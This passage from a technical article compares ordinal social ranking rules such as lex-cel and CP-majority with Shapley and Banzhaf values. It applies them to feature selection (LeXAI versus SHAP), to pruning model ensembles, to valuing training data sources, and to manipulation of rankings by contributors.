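Under the second option, whoever decides which judgement is weakest determines the winner by that choice alone. The third option reintroduces magnitudes, because a Bradley–Terry strength measures how reliably one coalition beats another. One could calculate Shapley values directly from these strengths. Those values would explain the judge's preferences, but they would still depend on choosing a logarithmic scale rather than, say, the share of comparisons won.

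CP-majority doesn't require a ranking. Haret and colleagues define it for any set of judgements, complete or not and transitive or not, and each judged swap counts as a vote. Khani, Endriss and colleagues (2020), in *Social ranking rules for incomplete power relations*, likewise study rules whose input need not compare every pair of coalitions. However, skipping the ranking step lets contradictions in the judgements carry over into the result. In the cycle above, the first judgement favours component 2 over 3, the second favours 1 over 2, and the third favours 3 over 1. With no other judgements, CP-majority returns a cycle among the three components, which a consistent ranking of the same three coalitions could not produce.

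A wrong answer also does less harm as one vote than during a sort, where it can put a coalition far from its proper place and affect many later comparisons. This is a reason to use direct swaps when judges are often inconsistent.

### Which comparisons to buy

Random coalitions are inefficient for CP-majority. Scoring 200 random coalitions drawn from twenty components should yield fewer than two usable swaps in total across all 190 pairs of components. It is much better to pick a group S of ten components and score S with each of the ten outsiders in turn. Those ten runs give 45 swaps, exactly one for each pair of outsiders. Twenty such groups use the same 200 runs and give 900 swaps, or nearly five per pair of components on average.

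Five swaps are enough only when the comparison is lopsided. If i would win 60% of all its swaps against j, it wins a majority of five random swaps about 68% of the time, and a majority of a hundred about 98% of the time. Sampling can stop once the lead is larger than the number of swaps left, because the winner is then certain. With ten components, each pair has 256 swaps, so a lead of 60 after 200 is final.

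One way to estimate the ordinal Banzhaf index is to add the components one at a time in a random order, which tests the addition of each component once. The empty coalition and the full set are the same in every order, so they need to be run only once. With twenty components, 200 runs cover about ten orders. However, random orders give each coalition size equal weight, as the Shapley value does, while the Banzhaf index gives each coalition equal weight. An engineer would have to reweight the results or choose each coalition S at random instead.

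For lex-cel, the most useful coalitions to score are the best ones. If the scores are monotone, the n coalitions with one component missing are enough, provided their scores differ. With judgements instead of scores, 25 comparisons are enough to sort ten such coalitions. Without monotonicity, a partial search can be conclusive only if something rules out a better coalition among those not yet scored. *Winners in social ranking under incomplete knowledge*, by Ravier, Konieczny and colleagues, studies which comparisons to ask for when only the top component matters. A component is a *necessary winner* if it comes first however the missing comparisons turn out, so no more comparisons are needed once there is one.

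### Several rankings of the same coalitions

An engineer may also have several rankings of the same coalitions, such as one by accuracy and another by speed, or one for each test input or training run. Shapley values are additive, so the values for different score functions can be summed, but rankings can't be combined this way. If the rankings come from repeated runs with one metric, the engineer can average the scores and rank the coalitions once. It is harder to decide how to combine rankings that use different metrics or come from judges who give no scores.

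Suzuki considers rules that take a whole collection of coalitional rankings, each of which may cover different coalitions. The rankings have no names, so the rule treats them all alike. Three conditions describe how a rule might behave as the collection changes:

- *Cut equivalence*: if one ranking ends with a coalition with which another begins, joining the two into one long ranking changes nothing. In tennis, if a doubles pair beats a second pair in the main draw, and the second pair beat a third in the qualifying rounds, people readily put the three in that order.
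- *Consistency*: split every ranking into two parts, for instance coalitions with and without a certain component. If i ranks at least as high as j on both sets of parts, it does so on the whole, however the parts fit together.
- *Union consistency*: if i ranks at least as high as j under one collection of rankings, and also under another, it does so when the two collections are put side by side.

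In the second and third conditions, a strict preference on one side must also remain strict in the result.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but any two of them conflict. Cut equivalence and consistency, together with neutrality, allow only the rule that always ties all components. Cut equivalence and union consistency also allow only that rule. Consistency and union consistency together rule out every method that agrees with lex-cel when there is just one ranking.

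Cut equivalence is a problem because it lets one add coalitions to a ranking without changing how two components compare. For example, one ranking might contain only the coalition 13, while in a second ranking 13 and 23 tie. Components 1 and 2 play identical roles in the second ranking, so by union consistency adding it can't affect how they compare. Joining the two rankings through 13 gives a single class containing 13 and 23, where 1 and 2 must tie by neutrality. They must therefore also have tied in the first ranking.

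The same trick removes real differences. Suppose that 1 alone and 3 alone tie at the top, and that 2 alone and 4 alone tie below them. This ranking can be split into three: 1 ties with 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 ties with 2. By the argument just given, components 1 and 2 must tie in each of the three, so union consistency requires them to tie in the full ranking too, even though 1 alone ranks above 2 alone.

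Cut equivalence is the easiest of the three to give up. It makes sense to join two batches from the same benchmark through a common coalition, but not to join a ranking by accuracy to a ranking by speed, because the least accurate coalition can also be the fastest.

The conflict between the other two conditions is harder to avoid. Take two metrics:

Metric A: 1 ≻ 23

Metric B: 2 and 13 tie

Lex-cel ranks component 1 above component 2 under metric A and ties them under metric B, so by union consistency 1 must rank above 2 overall. The data can also be split by coalition size. Among single components, metric A includes only 1 and metric B includes only 2. Swapping the two components has the same effect as swapping the metrics, whose names don't matter, so the components tie. They also tie on the pairs, 23 and 13, for the same reason. By consistency, 1 and 2 must then tie overall, which contradicts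 the first result.

Suzuki proves that, even if we keep only union consistency, no rule can satisfy it while also agreeing with lex-cel on single rankings, ignoring coalitions that contain both or neither of the two components compared, and avoiding cycles of three. The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of modest requirements. Here the lex-cel order from each coalitional ranking serves as a ballot.

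### Pareto-extension lex-cel

Suzuki's solution is to accept more ties. *Pareto-extension lex-cel* applies lex-cel to each coalitional ranking separately and places i strictly above j only if at least one of the resulting orders favours i and none favours j. Otherwise the two tie. The method is named after a voting rule of Amartya Sen's that avoids Arrow's result in the same way.

Consider three models in an ensemble. Model a is the most accurate but slow:

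| Metric | Coalitions, best to worst | Lex-cel order |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | abc, ab, ac, bc, a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Speed | b, c, bc, a, ab, ac, abc | b, c, a |

Both metrics favour b over c, so b ranks above c. The metrics disagree about a and b, and about a and c, so a ties with both. These ties are not transitive and mean only that the metrics conflict. The ranking gives an engineer who has to drop one model a reason to drop c rather than b, but no guidance about a.

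The strict comparisons never form a cycle. If every metric that separates a from b ranks a higher, and every metric that separates b from c ranks b higher, then no metric can rank c above a, because each lex-cel order is transitive. Suzuki proves that this is the only rule that agrees with lex-cel on single rankings and satisfies four other conditions. Two are weaker forms of consistency and union consistency, which apply only when i is strictly ahead on both sides. The third is a version of coalitional anonymity, and the fourth requires that a ranking in which i and j play identical roles have no effect on how they compare.

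Ties become more common as rankings are added. If each of k rankings orders two components at random, all k agree with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is a half for two rankings and 6% for five. Even clear differences can be lost. If i is better than j and each ranking independently places i higher with probability 90%, ten rankings all agree only 35% of the time, and fifty about once in 200. The rule may be useful for three or four metrics that all matter, but with one ranking per test input it would tie nearly everything.

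It also ignores the amount of support. One ranking in favour of i and nine ties put i ahead, but nine rankings in favour and one against produce a tie. Suzuki makes a related point about union consistency, which requires the same result when the whole collection of rankings is repeated. This requirement is inappropriate if each ranking is a sample and a firm conclusion needs enough of them.

Several other extensions make more decisions:

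- *Majority lex-cel* ranks i above j if more of the lex-cel orders favour i. It can form cycles, for the same reason as ordinary majority voting.
- A supermajority version requires a fixed share of the orders. With a threshold above two thirds there are no cycles of three components.
- *Absolute lex-cel* adds up each component's class counts over all the rankings, top class with top class and so on, and compares the totals as lex-cel would. It always returns a proper ranking.

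In the ensemble example, absolute lex-cel gives the order b, c, a. This order depends on the place of the coalition abc, which should not affect the comparison of a and c because abc contains both. If abc moved from first to last place by accuracy, the other accuracy classes would all move up one, and the order would become b, a, c.

### Ranking the criteria first

When some criteria matter more than others, such as accuracy more than speed, the ranking method can take this into account. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making*, propose *multi-criteria lex-cel*, which starts from a ranking of the criteria. Each option has a graded label for each criterion, such as "very healthy" or "unhealthy" for a food. Within the most important class of criteria, the rule subtracts each option's number of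 strongly negative labels from its number of strongly positive ones, and the option with the higher result wins. If two options are tied, the rule compares their weaker labels, and then moves to the next class of criteria.

In one of their examples with five options, the winner has only a mildly positive label on the most important criterion and neutral labels on the rest. The option that comes last has a strongly negative label on that criterion and a strongly positive one on another, but labels on less important criteria cannot make up for a worse label on the most important one.

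The method doesn't take several coalitional rankings directly. Ordinary lex-cel is the special case in which every coalition is a criterion, with a positive label for its members and a neutral one for non-members. The method can cover two metrics if each coalition's result on each metric is a separate criterion and all the accuracy results are placed above all the speed results. The rule then gives the lex-cel order by accuracy and uses speed only to break ties. For the ensemble, the order is a, b, c, and speed doesn't affect it.

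## Experiments that compare lex-cel with SHAP for selecting features

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It explains a single prediction by estimating each feature's Shapley value, treating the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. It simulates a missing feature by drawing values from that feature's distribution in the data, according to *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023).

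Feature attribution methods rank features, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) calls SHAP arguably the most popular such method. Feature selection returns a subset of the features, which one can get from a ranking by keeping the first k. Gourvès and colleagues propose using lex-cel instead of the Shapley value to select features this way, and in 2025 they tested their method, *LeXAI*, against SHAP on public datasets.

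### How LeXAI ranks the features behind one prediction

LeXAI ranks the features separately for each data point x. For every coalition S, it keeps the features in S at their values in x, perturbs all the others, and measures how far the model's prediction moves. Gourvès and colleagues define the score as minus the total deviation:

v(S) = −Σ |f(x_p) − f(x)|

Here f is the trained model and the sum runs over the perturbed copies x_p. In practice, the deviations are averaged over a sample of perturbations. A score near zero means the features in S nearly determine the prediction on their own. Lex-cel then uses these scores to rank the features.

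Suppose a model approves a loan (output 1) only if income and credit history are both good, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). It refuses an applicant with a good income and a poor history. Suppose also that a perturbed feature is equally likely to be good or poor.

| Features kept at the applicant's values | Share of perturbed cases approved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| History | 0 | 0 |
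| None | 1/4 | −0.25 |
| Income | 1/2 | −0.5 |

History ranks first because it belongs to both coalitions in the top class, while income belongs to only one. The score isn't monotone, because fixing the good income moves the perturbed predictions further from the refusal.

### The test against SHAP

For each data point and each k, Gourvès and colleagues kept the k highest-ranked features unchanged and perturbed the rest 1,000 times. They did this with LeXAI's ranking and with SHAP's, and averaged the F1 score for classification tasks and the mean squared error for regression tasks.

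LeXAI did better than SHAP in the vast majority of the experiments, particularly on regression tasks. It did at least as well when k was small and consistently better when k was larger. Gourvès and colleagues also argue that the features LeXAI selects are less correlated with each other. Their extended abstract gives no error figures or correlations, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

### Running times

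The running times do come with figures. Gourvès and colleagues list them for eight datasets without giving a unit or describing the hardware, so only the ratios are informative:

| Dataset | Data points | Features | LeXAI | LeXAI approximation | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raisin | 900 | 7 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 59.0 |
| Rice | 3,810 | 7 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 250.0 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 8 | 42.9 | 2.9 | 482.3 |
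| Concrete | 1,030 | 8 | 10.4 | 0.7 | 90.8 |
| Tic Tac Toe | 957 | 9 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 137.8 |
| Flare | 322 | 12 | 49.1 | 0.2 | 247.1 |
| Bike | 731 | 13 | 287.0 | 0.7 | 587.1 |
| Cervical | 858 | 15 | 1,325.0 | 1.0 | 707.8 |

LeXAI was faster than SHAP on seven of the eight datasets, by a factor of more than twelve on Raisin, but it took almost twice as long on Cervical. From Raisin to Cervical, the time per data point grew about 13-fold for SHAP and almost 300-fold for LeXAI. LeXAI scores all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features, while the usual SHAP software, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values from a limited sample of coalitions.

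LeXAI's times are nearly proportional to the number of data points multiplied by 2ⁿ. By extrapolation, a thousand data points with 20 features would take 40,000 to 50,000 units, or about half a day if the units are seconds. On the same assumption, 30 features would take more than a year.

### A shortcut that amounts to leave-one-out

To avoid this cost, Gourvès and colleagues also tested their approximation, which scores only the full set and the coalitions missing one feature. It gives the leave-one-out ranking. Here the full set always scores 0 because nothing is perturbed, so a feature's leave-one-out value is the average change in the prediction when only that feature varies.

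The approximation took one unit of time on Cervical, compared with 1,325 for LeXAI and about 708 for SHAP. Gourvès and colleagues found that it performed worse than LeXAI but better than SHAP. Since the approximation is leave-one-out, this suggests that much of LeXAI's advantage over SHAP may not depend on lex-cel.

LeXAI and the approximation would produce identical rankings if the scores were monotone and removing each feature on its own gave a different score. Their performance differs, which suggests that these conditions often fail. The loan example shows how monotonicity can fail, and a tic-tac-toe board shows the effect ties can have.

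The Tic Tac Toe data consist of finished boards. The nine squares are the features, and the task is to predict whether X has won. If X fills both the top row and the left column, fixing either line is enough to guarantee a perfect model's prediction, so every coalition that contains a complete line scores 0. The corner shared by the two lines belongs to all 112 of these coalitions, each of the other four squares in the lines to 80, and each of the four squares outside the lines to 56. Lex-cel therefore ranks the corner first, then the rest of the two lines, then the squares outside them.

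Leave-one-out also ranks the corner first, but it gives the other eight squares a value of zero, because changing any one of them leaves at least one line intact. With k = 4, LeXAI keeps the corner and three of the other four squares in the lines, so it always keeps a complete line. Leave-one-out has to choose three of the eight tied squares, and if it chooses at random, it completes a line 21% of the time.

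### Did the rule or the score make the difference?

The comparison with SHAP may change the score function as well as the ranking rule. SHAP normally uses the prediction itself as the payoff, while LeXAI scores a coalition by how close the perturbed predictions stay to the original. Gourvès and colleagues describe both methods in their slides as rankings based on the same v, but in the extended abstract they refer to SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it and to Kernel SHAP. If they ran the software with its standard payoff, the two methods used different score functions.

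The choice of score function alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model adds two independent inputs. The first is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and the second is equally likely to be −1 or 1. For a case with inputs 0 and 1, SHAP's standard payoff gives the first input a value of 0, because it is at its average, and the second a value of 1.

Perturbing the first input while keeping the second moves the prediction by 6.7 on average, whereas perturbing the second while keeping the first moves it by only 1. In a test of this kind, SHAP would keep the wrong input. But the Shapley values of LeXAI's score function are 6.3 and 0.7, so they rank the inputs correctly, as lex-cel does. Such a result would favour measuring deviations over measuring predictions, but not lex-cel over the Shapley value. A fair comparison of the rules has to apply both to the same scores.

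### The best set is already in the table

The test also closely resembles LeXAI's score. The score measures how much the prediction changes when the features outside a coalition vary, and the test measures the error when the features outside the selected set vary. The two are most alike for regression, where one uses absolute differences and the other squared differences, and LeXAI did particularly well on regression.

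The resemblance may also help explain why LeXAI's advantage was more consistent for larger k. No coalition can score higher than the full set. If there are no ties, lex-cel ranks every member of the best coalition other than the full set above every feature outside it. If that coalition has k members, LeXAI's first k features are the best possible set of that size. The coalition will often be large, since fixing more features usually keeps the prediction closer to the original.

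Leave-one-out has a similar guarantee when k is n − 1, because the feature it ranks last is always the one whose removal does the least harm. The guarantee doesn't extend to small k. In the three-feature example, the feature that lex-cel ranks first is the worst one to keep on its own.

It is reasonable to design a method for the criterion used to evaluate it, and someone who wants features that keep a prediction stable should measure that stability. But LeXAI scores every coalition before it ranks anything, so the best set of each size can be read from the scores. For Cervical, this means searching 32,768 scores for the highest at each size, with no further calls to the model. On those scores, lex-cel can equal this search but never beat it. Fresh perturbations could change the result slightly, because the scores are estimates.

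A ranking is still convenient when k is undecided, because the first four features always include the first three. But the best sets of different sizes may not be nested, and sometimes no reasonable ranking can produce them. On the tic-tac-toe board, the best sets of three squares are the top row and the left column, which swap places when the board is reflected in the diagonal through their shared corner. If the perturbations have the same symmetry, any rule that ignores the features' names must tie each square in the row with its mirror image in the column. Lex-cel, Shapley and leave-one-out can then put a complete line in the first three places only if the ties happen to be broken the right way, whereas a search over sets of three finds one immediately.

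In the extended abstract, Gourvès and colleagues compare LeXAI only with SHAP and the approximation. Comparing each ranking with the best set of each size would show how much error the ranking adds. A comparison with forward selection, which starts with the best single feature and repeatedly adds whichever feature improves the score most, would also be useful. With 15 features, forward selection takes 120 evaluations per data point. If it did about as well as LeXAI on real data, there would be little reason to score every coalition.

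### From a stable prediction to a simpler model

Gourvès and colleagues want to identify features for simplified models, but their experiments only perturb the full model's inputs. A model retrained on fewer features can adjust to the missing ones, so a selection that works well in one setting may work badly in the other.

This matters for their claim about correlated features. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from two identical temperature columns and a humidity column, which is independent of temperature:

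prediction = 5 × temperature A + 5 × temperature B + 4 × humidity

Suppose the three columns have the same symmetric distribution, and take a day on which all three are average. Perturbing either temperature column then changes the prediction more than perturbing humidity does, whatever else varies. LeXAI therefore ranks both temperature columns above humidity, and with k = 2 it selects both, although they contain the same information. That is the right choice for the perturbation test, but a retrained model could reproduce the original predictions exactly from one temperature column and humidity, and not from the two temperature columns.

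The Shapley values of the same scores also rank both temperature columns highest. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* notes that SHAP's use of many coalitions reduces the problem of correlated features without solving it. LeXAI may well have selected less correlated features on the datasets tested, but lex-cel doesn't guarantee this.

A simplified model also needs one set of features for everybody, while LeXAI produces a different ranking for each data point. A hospital couldn't use those rankings directly to decide which measurements to stop collecting. Gourvès and colleagues list global explanation, which describes the model as a whole, as future work. A global version would need to be compared with other methods, such as SAGE, a Shapley method that measures importance over a whole dataset. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, by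 Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka, evaluates feature selections based on SAGE.

Another limitation of LeXAI's ranking for explaining a single prediction is that it doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect. With the standard payoff, SHAP gives the refused loan applicant's income a value of +0.125 and the credit history −0.375, which means the income counted in favour of approval and the history against it. LeXAI ranks history above income but doesn't show that they pulled in opposite directions. The Shapley values of the deviation scores would show it here, at −0.125 for income and +0.375 for history, because a refusal coded as 0 can change in only one direction. In regression, though, a prediction can move up or down, and the absolute value in the score treats both alike, so an input far above its average and another equally far below can get the same Shapley value.

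Sometimes a set of features explains a prediction better than any ranking. *The Explanation Game* describes Anchors, a method that selects subsets of features that each encode a rule for a prediction. On the tic-tac-toe board, "X has the whole top row" and "X has the whole left column" are each a complete reason for predicting a win. Lex-cel correctly ranks the corner they share first among the nine squares, but its ranking doesn't show which squares form a line.

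## Ranking ensemble members and training data

No published study appears to have applied a social ranking rule to ensemble members or training data. Suzuki, whose November 2026 paper surveys earlier work on such rules, mentions computer simulations about manipulation and explainable AI, but none about these two uses. Researchers have tested Shapley and Banzhaf values on both, which provides some evidence about ranking models and data in general. One has to work through examples to see what ordinal rules would add.

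Ensembles are the easier case because no model has to be retrained. Once each model's predictions on the test cases are saved, a laptop can score all 1,023 sub-ensembles of ten models in seconds.

### Three models ranked five ways

Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities that three classifiers, A, B and C, assign to the answer "yes". With no classifiers, the answer is a guess, and the accuracy is 0.50.

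| Sub-ensemble | AC | BC | AB | ABC | A | B | C | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

C is the weakest model alone, but it belongs to both of the best pairs. Each method handles this differently:

| Method | Ranking | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | A, B, C (0.123, 0.108, 0.078) | The accuracy a model adds on average when the models join in random order |
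| Leave-one-out | C, A, B (−0.01, −0.02, −0.03) | The accuracy the full ensemble loses without the model |
| Lex-cel | C, A, B | Membership of the best sub-ensembles |
| CP-majority | A beats B, C ties with both | Which of two models is the better choice for the same place |
| Ordinal Banzhaf | All tie at 2 | Whether adding the model usually helps |

The leave-one-out values are all negative, so dropping any one model improves the full ensemble. Dropping B improves it most and leaves A and C, the best pair. Lex-cel also ranks A and C as the top two, but Shapley's top two are A and B, the worst pair. Shapley does better if only one model can be kept, because its top-ranked model, A, scores 0.80, while lex-cel's, C, scores 0.70.

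The order A, C, B would give the best choice at both sizes. The Borda rule returns this order, with 19, 18 and 17 points, and so does CP-Borda, with scores of 2, 0 and −2. Neither rule guarantees the best choices in general. An engineer who has the whole table can see that AC is the best sub-ensemble, so here a ranking is more useful for giving credit than for choosing models.

A ranks above B in the Shapley order on every scale, because replacing B with A raises the accuracy whether or not C is present. C's last place, however, depends on the scale. Alone, C is 10 points less accurate than A, while BC is only 1 point more accurate than AB. C would overtake A if the gap between 0.82 and 0.83 counted for more than ten times its size, as it might in a contest where only the winner gets a prize.

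Lex-cel puts C above A because of that same one-point difference between BC and AB, which is ten cases in a test set of 1,000. If exactly one of the two pairs is right on about 60 of the 1,000 cases, a new test set of the same size would reverse the order of the pairs about one time in ten.

### How the models vote

These rankings could not conflict if each model cast a single vote. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) studies ensembles in which the answer with the most votes wins and a random draw settles ties. Under that rule, a pair is right when both members are right, and right half the time when only one is. Its accuracy is therefore the average of its members' accuracies, which gives 0.79 for AB, 0.75 for AC and 0.74 for BC.

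Replacing a model with a more accurate one now always helps, whether or not the third model is present. Leave-one-out and every rule that satisfies strict desirability therefore rank the models A, B, C. No pair can beat its better member, so the ranking is the same however well C's errors complement those of the other two.

In larger ensembles the ranking can depart from individual accuracy. For yes/no questions, Sarpe and colleagues derive a formula for each member's Banzhaf value on a single test case. Suppose n₊ of the n members answer correctly. Subtracting the value of a member that is wrong from the value of one that is right leaves:

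Banzhaf(right) − Banzhaf(wrong) = (number of ways to choose n₊ members from n) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The Banzhaf order therefore ranks members by accuracy, with close votes counting more. With five members, being right in a 3–2 vote counts twice as much as being right in a 4–1 vote. With 50 members, being right in a 25–25 tie counts about 60 million times as much as being right in a 45–5 vote, so a member can be right on nearly every easy case and gain almost nothing from it.

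The ranking also depends on what happens to the votes of absent members. An earlier paper, *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2021), keeps the threshold for success the same when members drop out. Each model contributes its probability for the correct answer, divided by the size of the full ensemble, and a coalition succeeds if the total reaches the threshold. If the threshold is one half, one model out of three can never succeed alone, because it contributes at most a third.

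Adding a model never lowers these scores, because no model contributes a negative amount. A harmful model therefore can't get a negative value, and Rozemberczki and Sarkar define a second game to measure responsibility for mistakes. This monotonicity would also make lex-cel rank models as leave-one-out does wherever removing different models leaves different scores. In the voting game of Sarpe and colleagues, however, adding a member can lower the score, because a wrong vote can turn a win into a tie.

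A fixed threshold works badly with many classes. Sarpe and colleagues give the example of 22 models, of which 8 vote for the right label and 2 for each of seven wrong ones. The ensemble gets the case right, but no coalition has the more than 11 correct votes needed to pass the threshold, so the threshold method gives every model zero credit. Even for yes/no questions, the Banzhaf rankings from a threshold game and from the actual voting rule rarely had a Kendall correlation above 0.5. The choice between these games would also matter for ordinal rules, because the two games order the coalitions differently.

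### Removing members from large ensembles

Ranking an ensemble's members lets an engineer prune it by keeping only the top k. Rozemberczki and Sarkar tested this on random forests of 50 decision trees that classified graphs from Reddit, Twitch and GitHub, with 1,000 graphs from each. They trained the trees on 40% of the graphs, used another 30% to estimate Shapley values, and tested the pruned forests on the rest. Their method did better than earlier pruning methods on the Reddit and Twitch data but not on the GitHub data.

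Sarpe and colleagues compared more rankings on six datasets, with forests of 50 trees, boosted ensembles of 150 models and mixed ensembles of 30. Their Shapley and Banzhaf rankings often produced some of the most accurate sub-ensembles, but ranking models by individual accuracy was hard to beat. On bank marketing data, the two approaches were equally good at every size of a boosted ensemble. On forest cover data, ranking by individual accuracy did better at intermediate sizes.

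They also built an ensemble from 22 prompt templates for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each template voted for one class per image. They ranked the templates on half of the images in each of three datasets and tested on the other half. The best sub-ensembles had at most 17 templates, and the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings matched or beat the ranking by individual accuracy. But they chose these sizes using the test images, so an engineer who had to fix k in advance might do a little worse.

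The algorithms avoid checking all 2ⁿ coalitions. For yes/no questions, they computed the values in less than a second even on the largest dataset, which used more than 80,000 cases for this step. With seven classes and 150 members, Banzhaf values took about two seconds and Shapley values more than four minutes. A refined algorithm cut the time for Shapley values to 77 seconds.

Ordinal rules can't use this shortcut, because it relies on additivity to average each member's values over the test cases. Lex-cel and CP-majority require every coalition's accuracy over all the cases. With stored predictions, it is feasible to enumerate the roughly one million coalitions of 20 models, but not the roughly 10¹⁵ coalitions of 50 trees.

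The alternative is to estimate the values by sampling coalitions, but this can produce a very inaccurate ranking. Sarpe and colleagues estimated the values of 50 trees from 2,500 random coalitions per tree. On the forest cover data, the Kendall correlation with the exact ranking was 0.97 for the Banzhaf estimates but 0.05 for the Shapley estimates, hardly better than a random order.

The likely reason is that the empty coalition scores zero in this game. The first tree to join is credited with its whole accuracy, nearly 0.9, while later trees change the score little. In 2,500 random orders, each tree comes first about 50 times, give or take 7, and this random variation outweighs the real differences between trees. Estimates of the Banzhaf value almost never involve the empty coalition.

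Comparing trees through swaps, as CP-majority does, would remove this source of error, and one can estimate differences in Shapley values the same way.

### From data points to data sources

Evaluating a coalition of training data points means training a new model on them. Tamine and colleagues point out that computing exact semivalues requires doing this for every subset, and even 100 data points have about 10³⁰ subsets. Researchers therefore estimate each point's value from a sample of subsets.

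Sampling is even less promising for ordinal rules, because one point among thousands barely changes the model. Training noise then decides most swaps. If the better of two points wins 50.5% of swaps, CP-majority would need about 27,000 random swaps to have a 95% chance of ranking the pair correctly, and each swap takes two training runs. The Banzhaf value's average also needs many runs, but it can benefit from the rare coalitions in which a point makes a large difference.

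Ranking is more practical if the components are whole sources, such as a dozen websites, hospitals or collections of text. Twelve sources form 4,095 non-empty coalitions. If a small model takes ten minutes to train, scoring all of them takes about a month on one machine, or 11 hours on 64. Replacing one source with another also changes much more of the data than replacing one point, so training noise matters less. However, the ranking can't be used to separate good data from bad within a source.

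Before training, experimenters have to decide whether leaving out a source shrinks the training set or whether the remaining sources fill the gap, for instance by repeating their documents. If the training set shrinks, a huge mediocre source may beat a small excellent one because of its size. If the remaining sources fill the gap, the comparison depends more on quality, but also on how useful each source remains when repeated. Both choices are reasonable, but they can order the coalitions differently.

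A coalition also indicates only which sources are present. Two mixtures of the same sources count as the same coalition even if one source makes up 90% of the first and 10% of the second, unless the engineer fixes the proportions beforehand. A ranking of sources can therefore suggest which one to drop or license first, but not how much of each to use.

The order of training may matter too. Liu and colleagues study this case for individual data points, and their method bases a point's credit on the position at which it joins. Twelve sources can form about 1.3 billion training sequences, counting those that use only some of the sources. Keeping the number at 4,095 requires mixing the sources at random or always presenting them in the same order.

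Even a good ranking of sources may not select the best combination. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that selection by Shapley value worked well mainly when many labels were wrong. With only twelve sources, an engineer can find the best combination of each size in the table of scores.

Tamine and colleagues describe practitioners who want a language model to be both helpful and harmless, and who choose training examples by a weighted sum of the two scores. If the weight changes, the most valuable examples may change too, and the practitioners have to retrain. Lex-cel applied to the weighted sum has the same problem. Ranking the coalitions separately for helpfulness and harmlessness avoids choosing a weight, but sources that help one and hurt the other may then stay unranked.

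### What a small proxy model has to get right

Few organisations could train their final model 4,095 times, so most would have to score the coalitions with a much smaller model, called a proxy. The proxy's scores will usually be lower than the final model's, but ordinal rules use only the order of the scores. If the coalitions have the same order and the same ties under both models, every ordinal rule gives the same ranking of the sources with either one.

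The Shapley ranking might not. Suppose three sources have the same coalitional ranking as the features in the three-feature example:

| Coalitions | Proxy accuracy | Large model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 123, 12, 13 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 23, 2, 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1, ∅ | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The middle score is below the midpoint of the other two for the proxy but above it for the large model, so source 1 moves from first to last in the Shapley ranking. Lex-cel ranks source 1 first at both scales, although a company that could license only one source would do badly with it at either.

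The order of the coalitions may change with scale. A small, clean source may be ideal for a short training run, but a run a hundred times as long would have to repeat it so often that a larger, messier source becomes more useful. A proxy trained on too little data to need any repetition can't reveal this change.

With twelve sources, CP-majority compares each pair through 1,024 swaps, enough to average out most independent errors in the proxy. But errors that come from repetition would favour the same clean source in coalition after coalition, so more swaps would not average them out.

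Lex-cel is more vulnerable to random errors, but an engineer can directly check the few top coalitions on which it depends:

1. Score all 4,095 coalitions with the proxy.
2. Train the large model on the 20 best.
3. Apply lex-cel to the large model's scores and treat all other coalitions as one class at the bottom.

By independence from the worst set, any strict order between two sources is then correct for the large model, provided that no coalition outside the 20 would have beaten any of those 20. The proxy only has to identify the coalitions near the top, not order them correctly. CP-majority has no equivalent shortcut because its 1,024 swaps include both good and bad coalitions.

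### When a contributor gains by sabotage

If payment or prestige depends on the ranking, the owners of models and data have a reason to influence it. Diehl and Wilson showed that the person who computes the values can also cheat by choosing a score function that favours certain contributors.

Under the Shapley value, a crude attack doesn't help the contributor that makes it. When Rozemberczki and Sarkar mixed random noise into the predictions of 10 of the 20 trees in a forest, even a little noise considerably lowered those trees' values. A more selective attack can succeed under some ordinal rules. *Social Ranking Manipulability for the CP-Majority, Banzhaf and Lexicographic Excellence Solutions* (Allouche, Escoffier and colleagues, 2020) studies components that deliberately weaken coalitions they belong to. A component can push any of its own coalitions down the ranking, but it can't raise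 them or affect coalitions it isn't in. The manipulation succeeds if it increases the number of rivals ranked below the component minus the number ranked above it.

Model A in the ensemble example can do this under the ordinal Banzhaf index, where all three models tie. Suppose its owner makes A extremely confident in its wrong answers. A's answers don't change, so it still scores 0.80 alone, but its mistakes now outweigh its partners' correct answers when the ensemble averages the probabilities. Say AB and AC fall to 0.79 and ABC to 0.785.

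Adding A to B or C still helps, because 0.79 is higher than 0.78 and 0.70. But adding B or C to A now hurts, because 0.79 is lower than 0.80. A keeps its index of 2 while B and C fall to 0, so A alone now ranks first. The best sub-ensemble is now BC, the only pair without A.

Under lex-cel, the same attack would move A from second place to last. A can't gain on any rival k under this rule. If A weakens a coalition that includes k, both lose a coalition at the same rank and gain one at the same lower rank, and if the coalition doesn't include k, only A is worse off. Allouche and colleagues use this to prove that no component can manipulate lex-cel.

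The plain CP-majority comparison is safe for a similar reason, since weakening A's coalitions can only cost A swaps against k. Problems begin when a rule combines the comparisons into a ranking. Suppose B, which is last in the Copeland-like ranking, lets BC fall from 0.83 to 0.815. B's results against A and C don't change, but AB now beats BC, so A beats C instead of tying with it:

| Copeland-like score | A | B | C |
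|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After | 2 | −1 | −1 |

B has climbed from last place to a tie for second by worsening the best pair it belongs to. The same attack works under the Kramer–Simpson-like method and CP-Borda.

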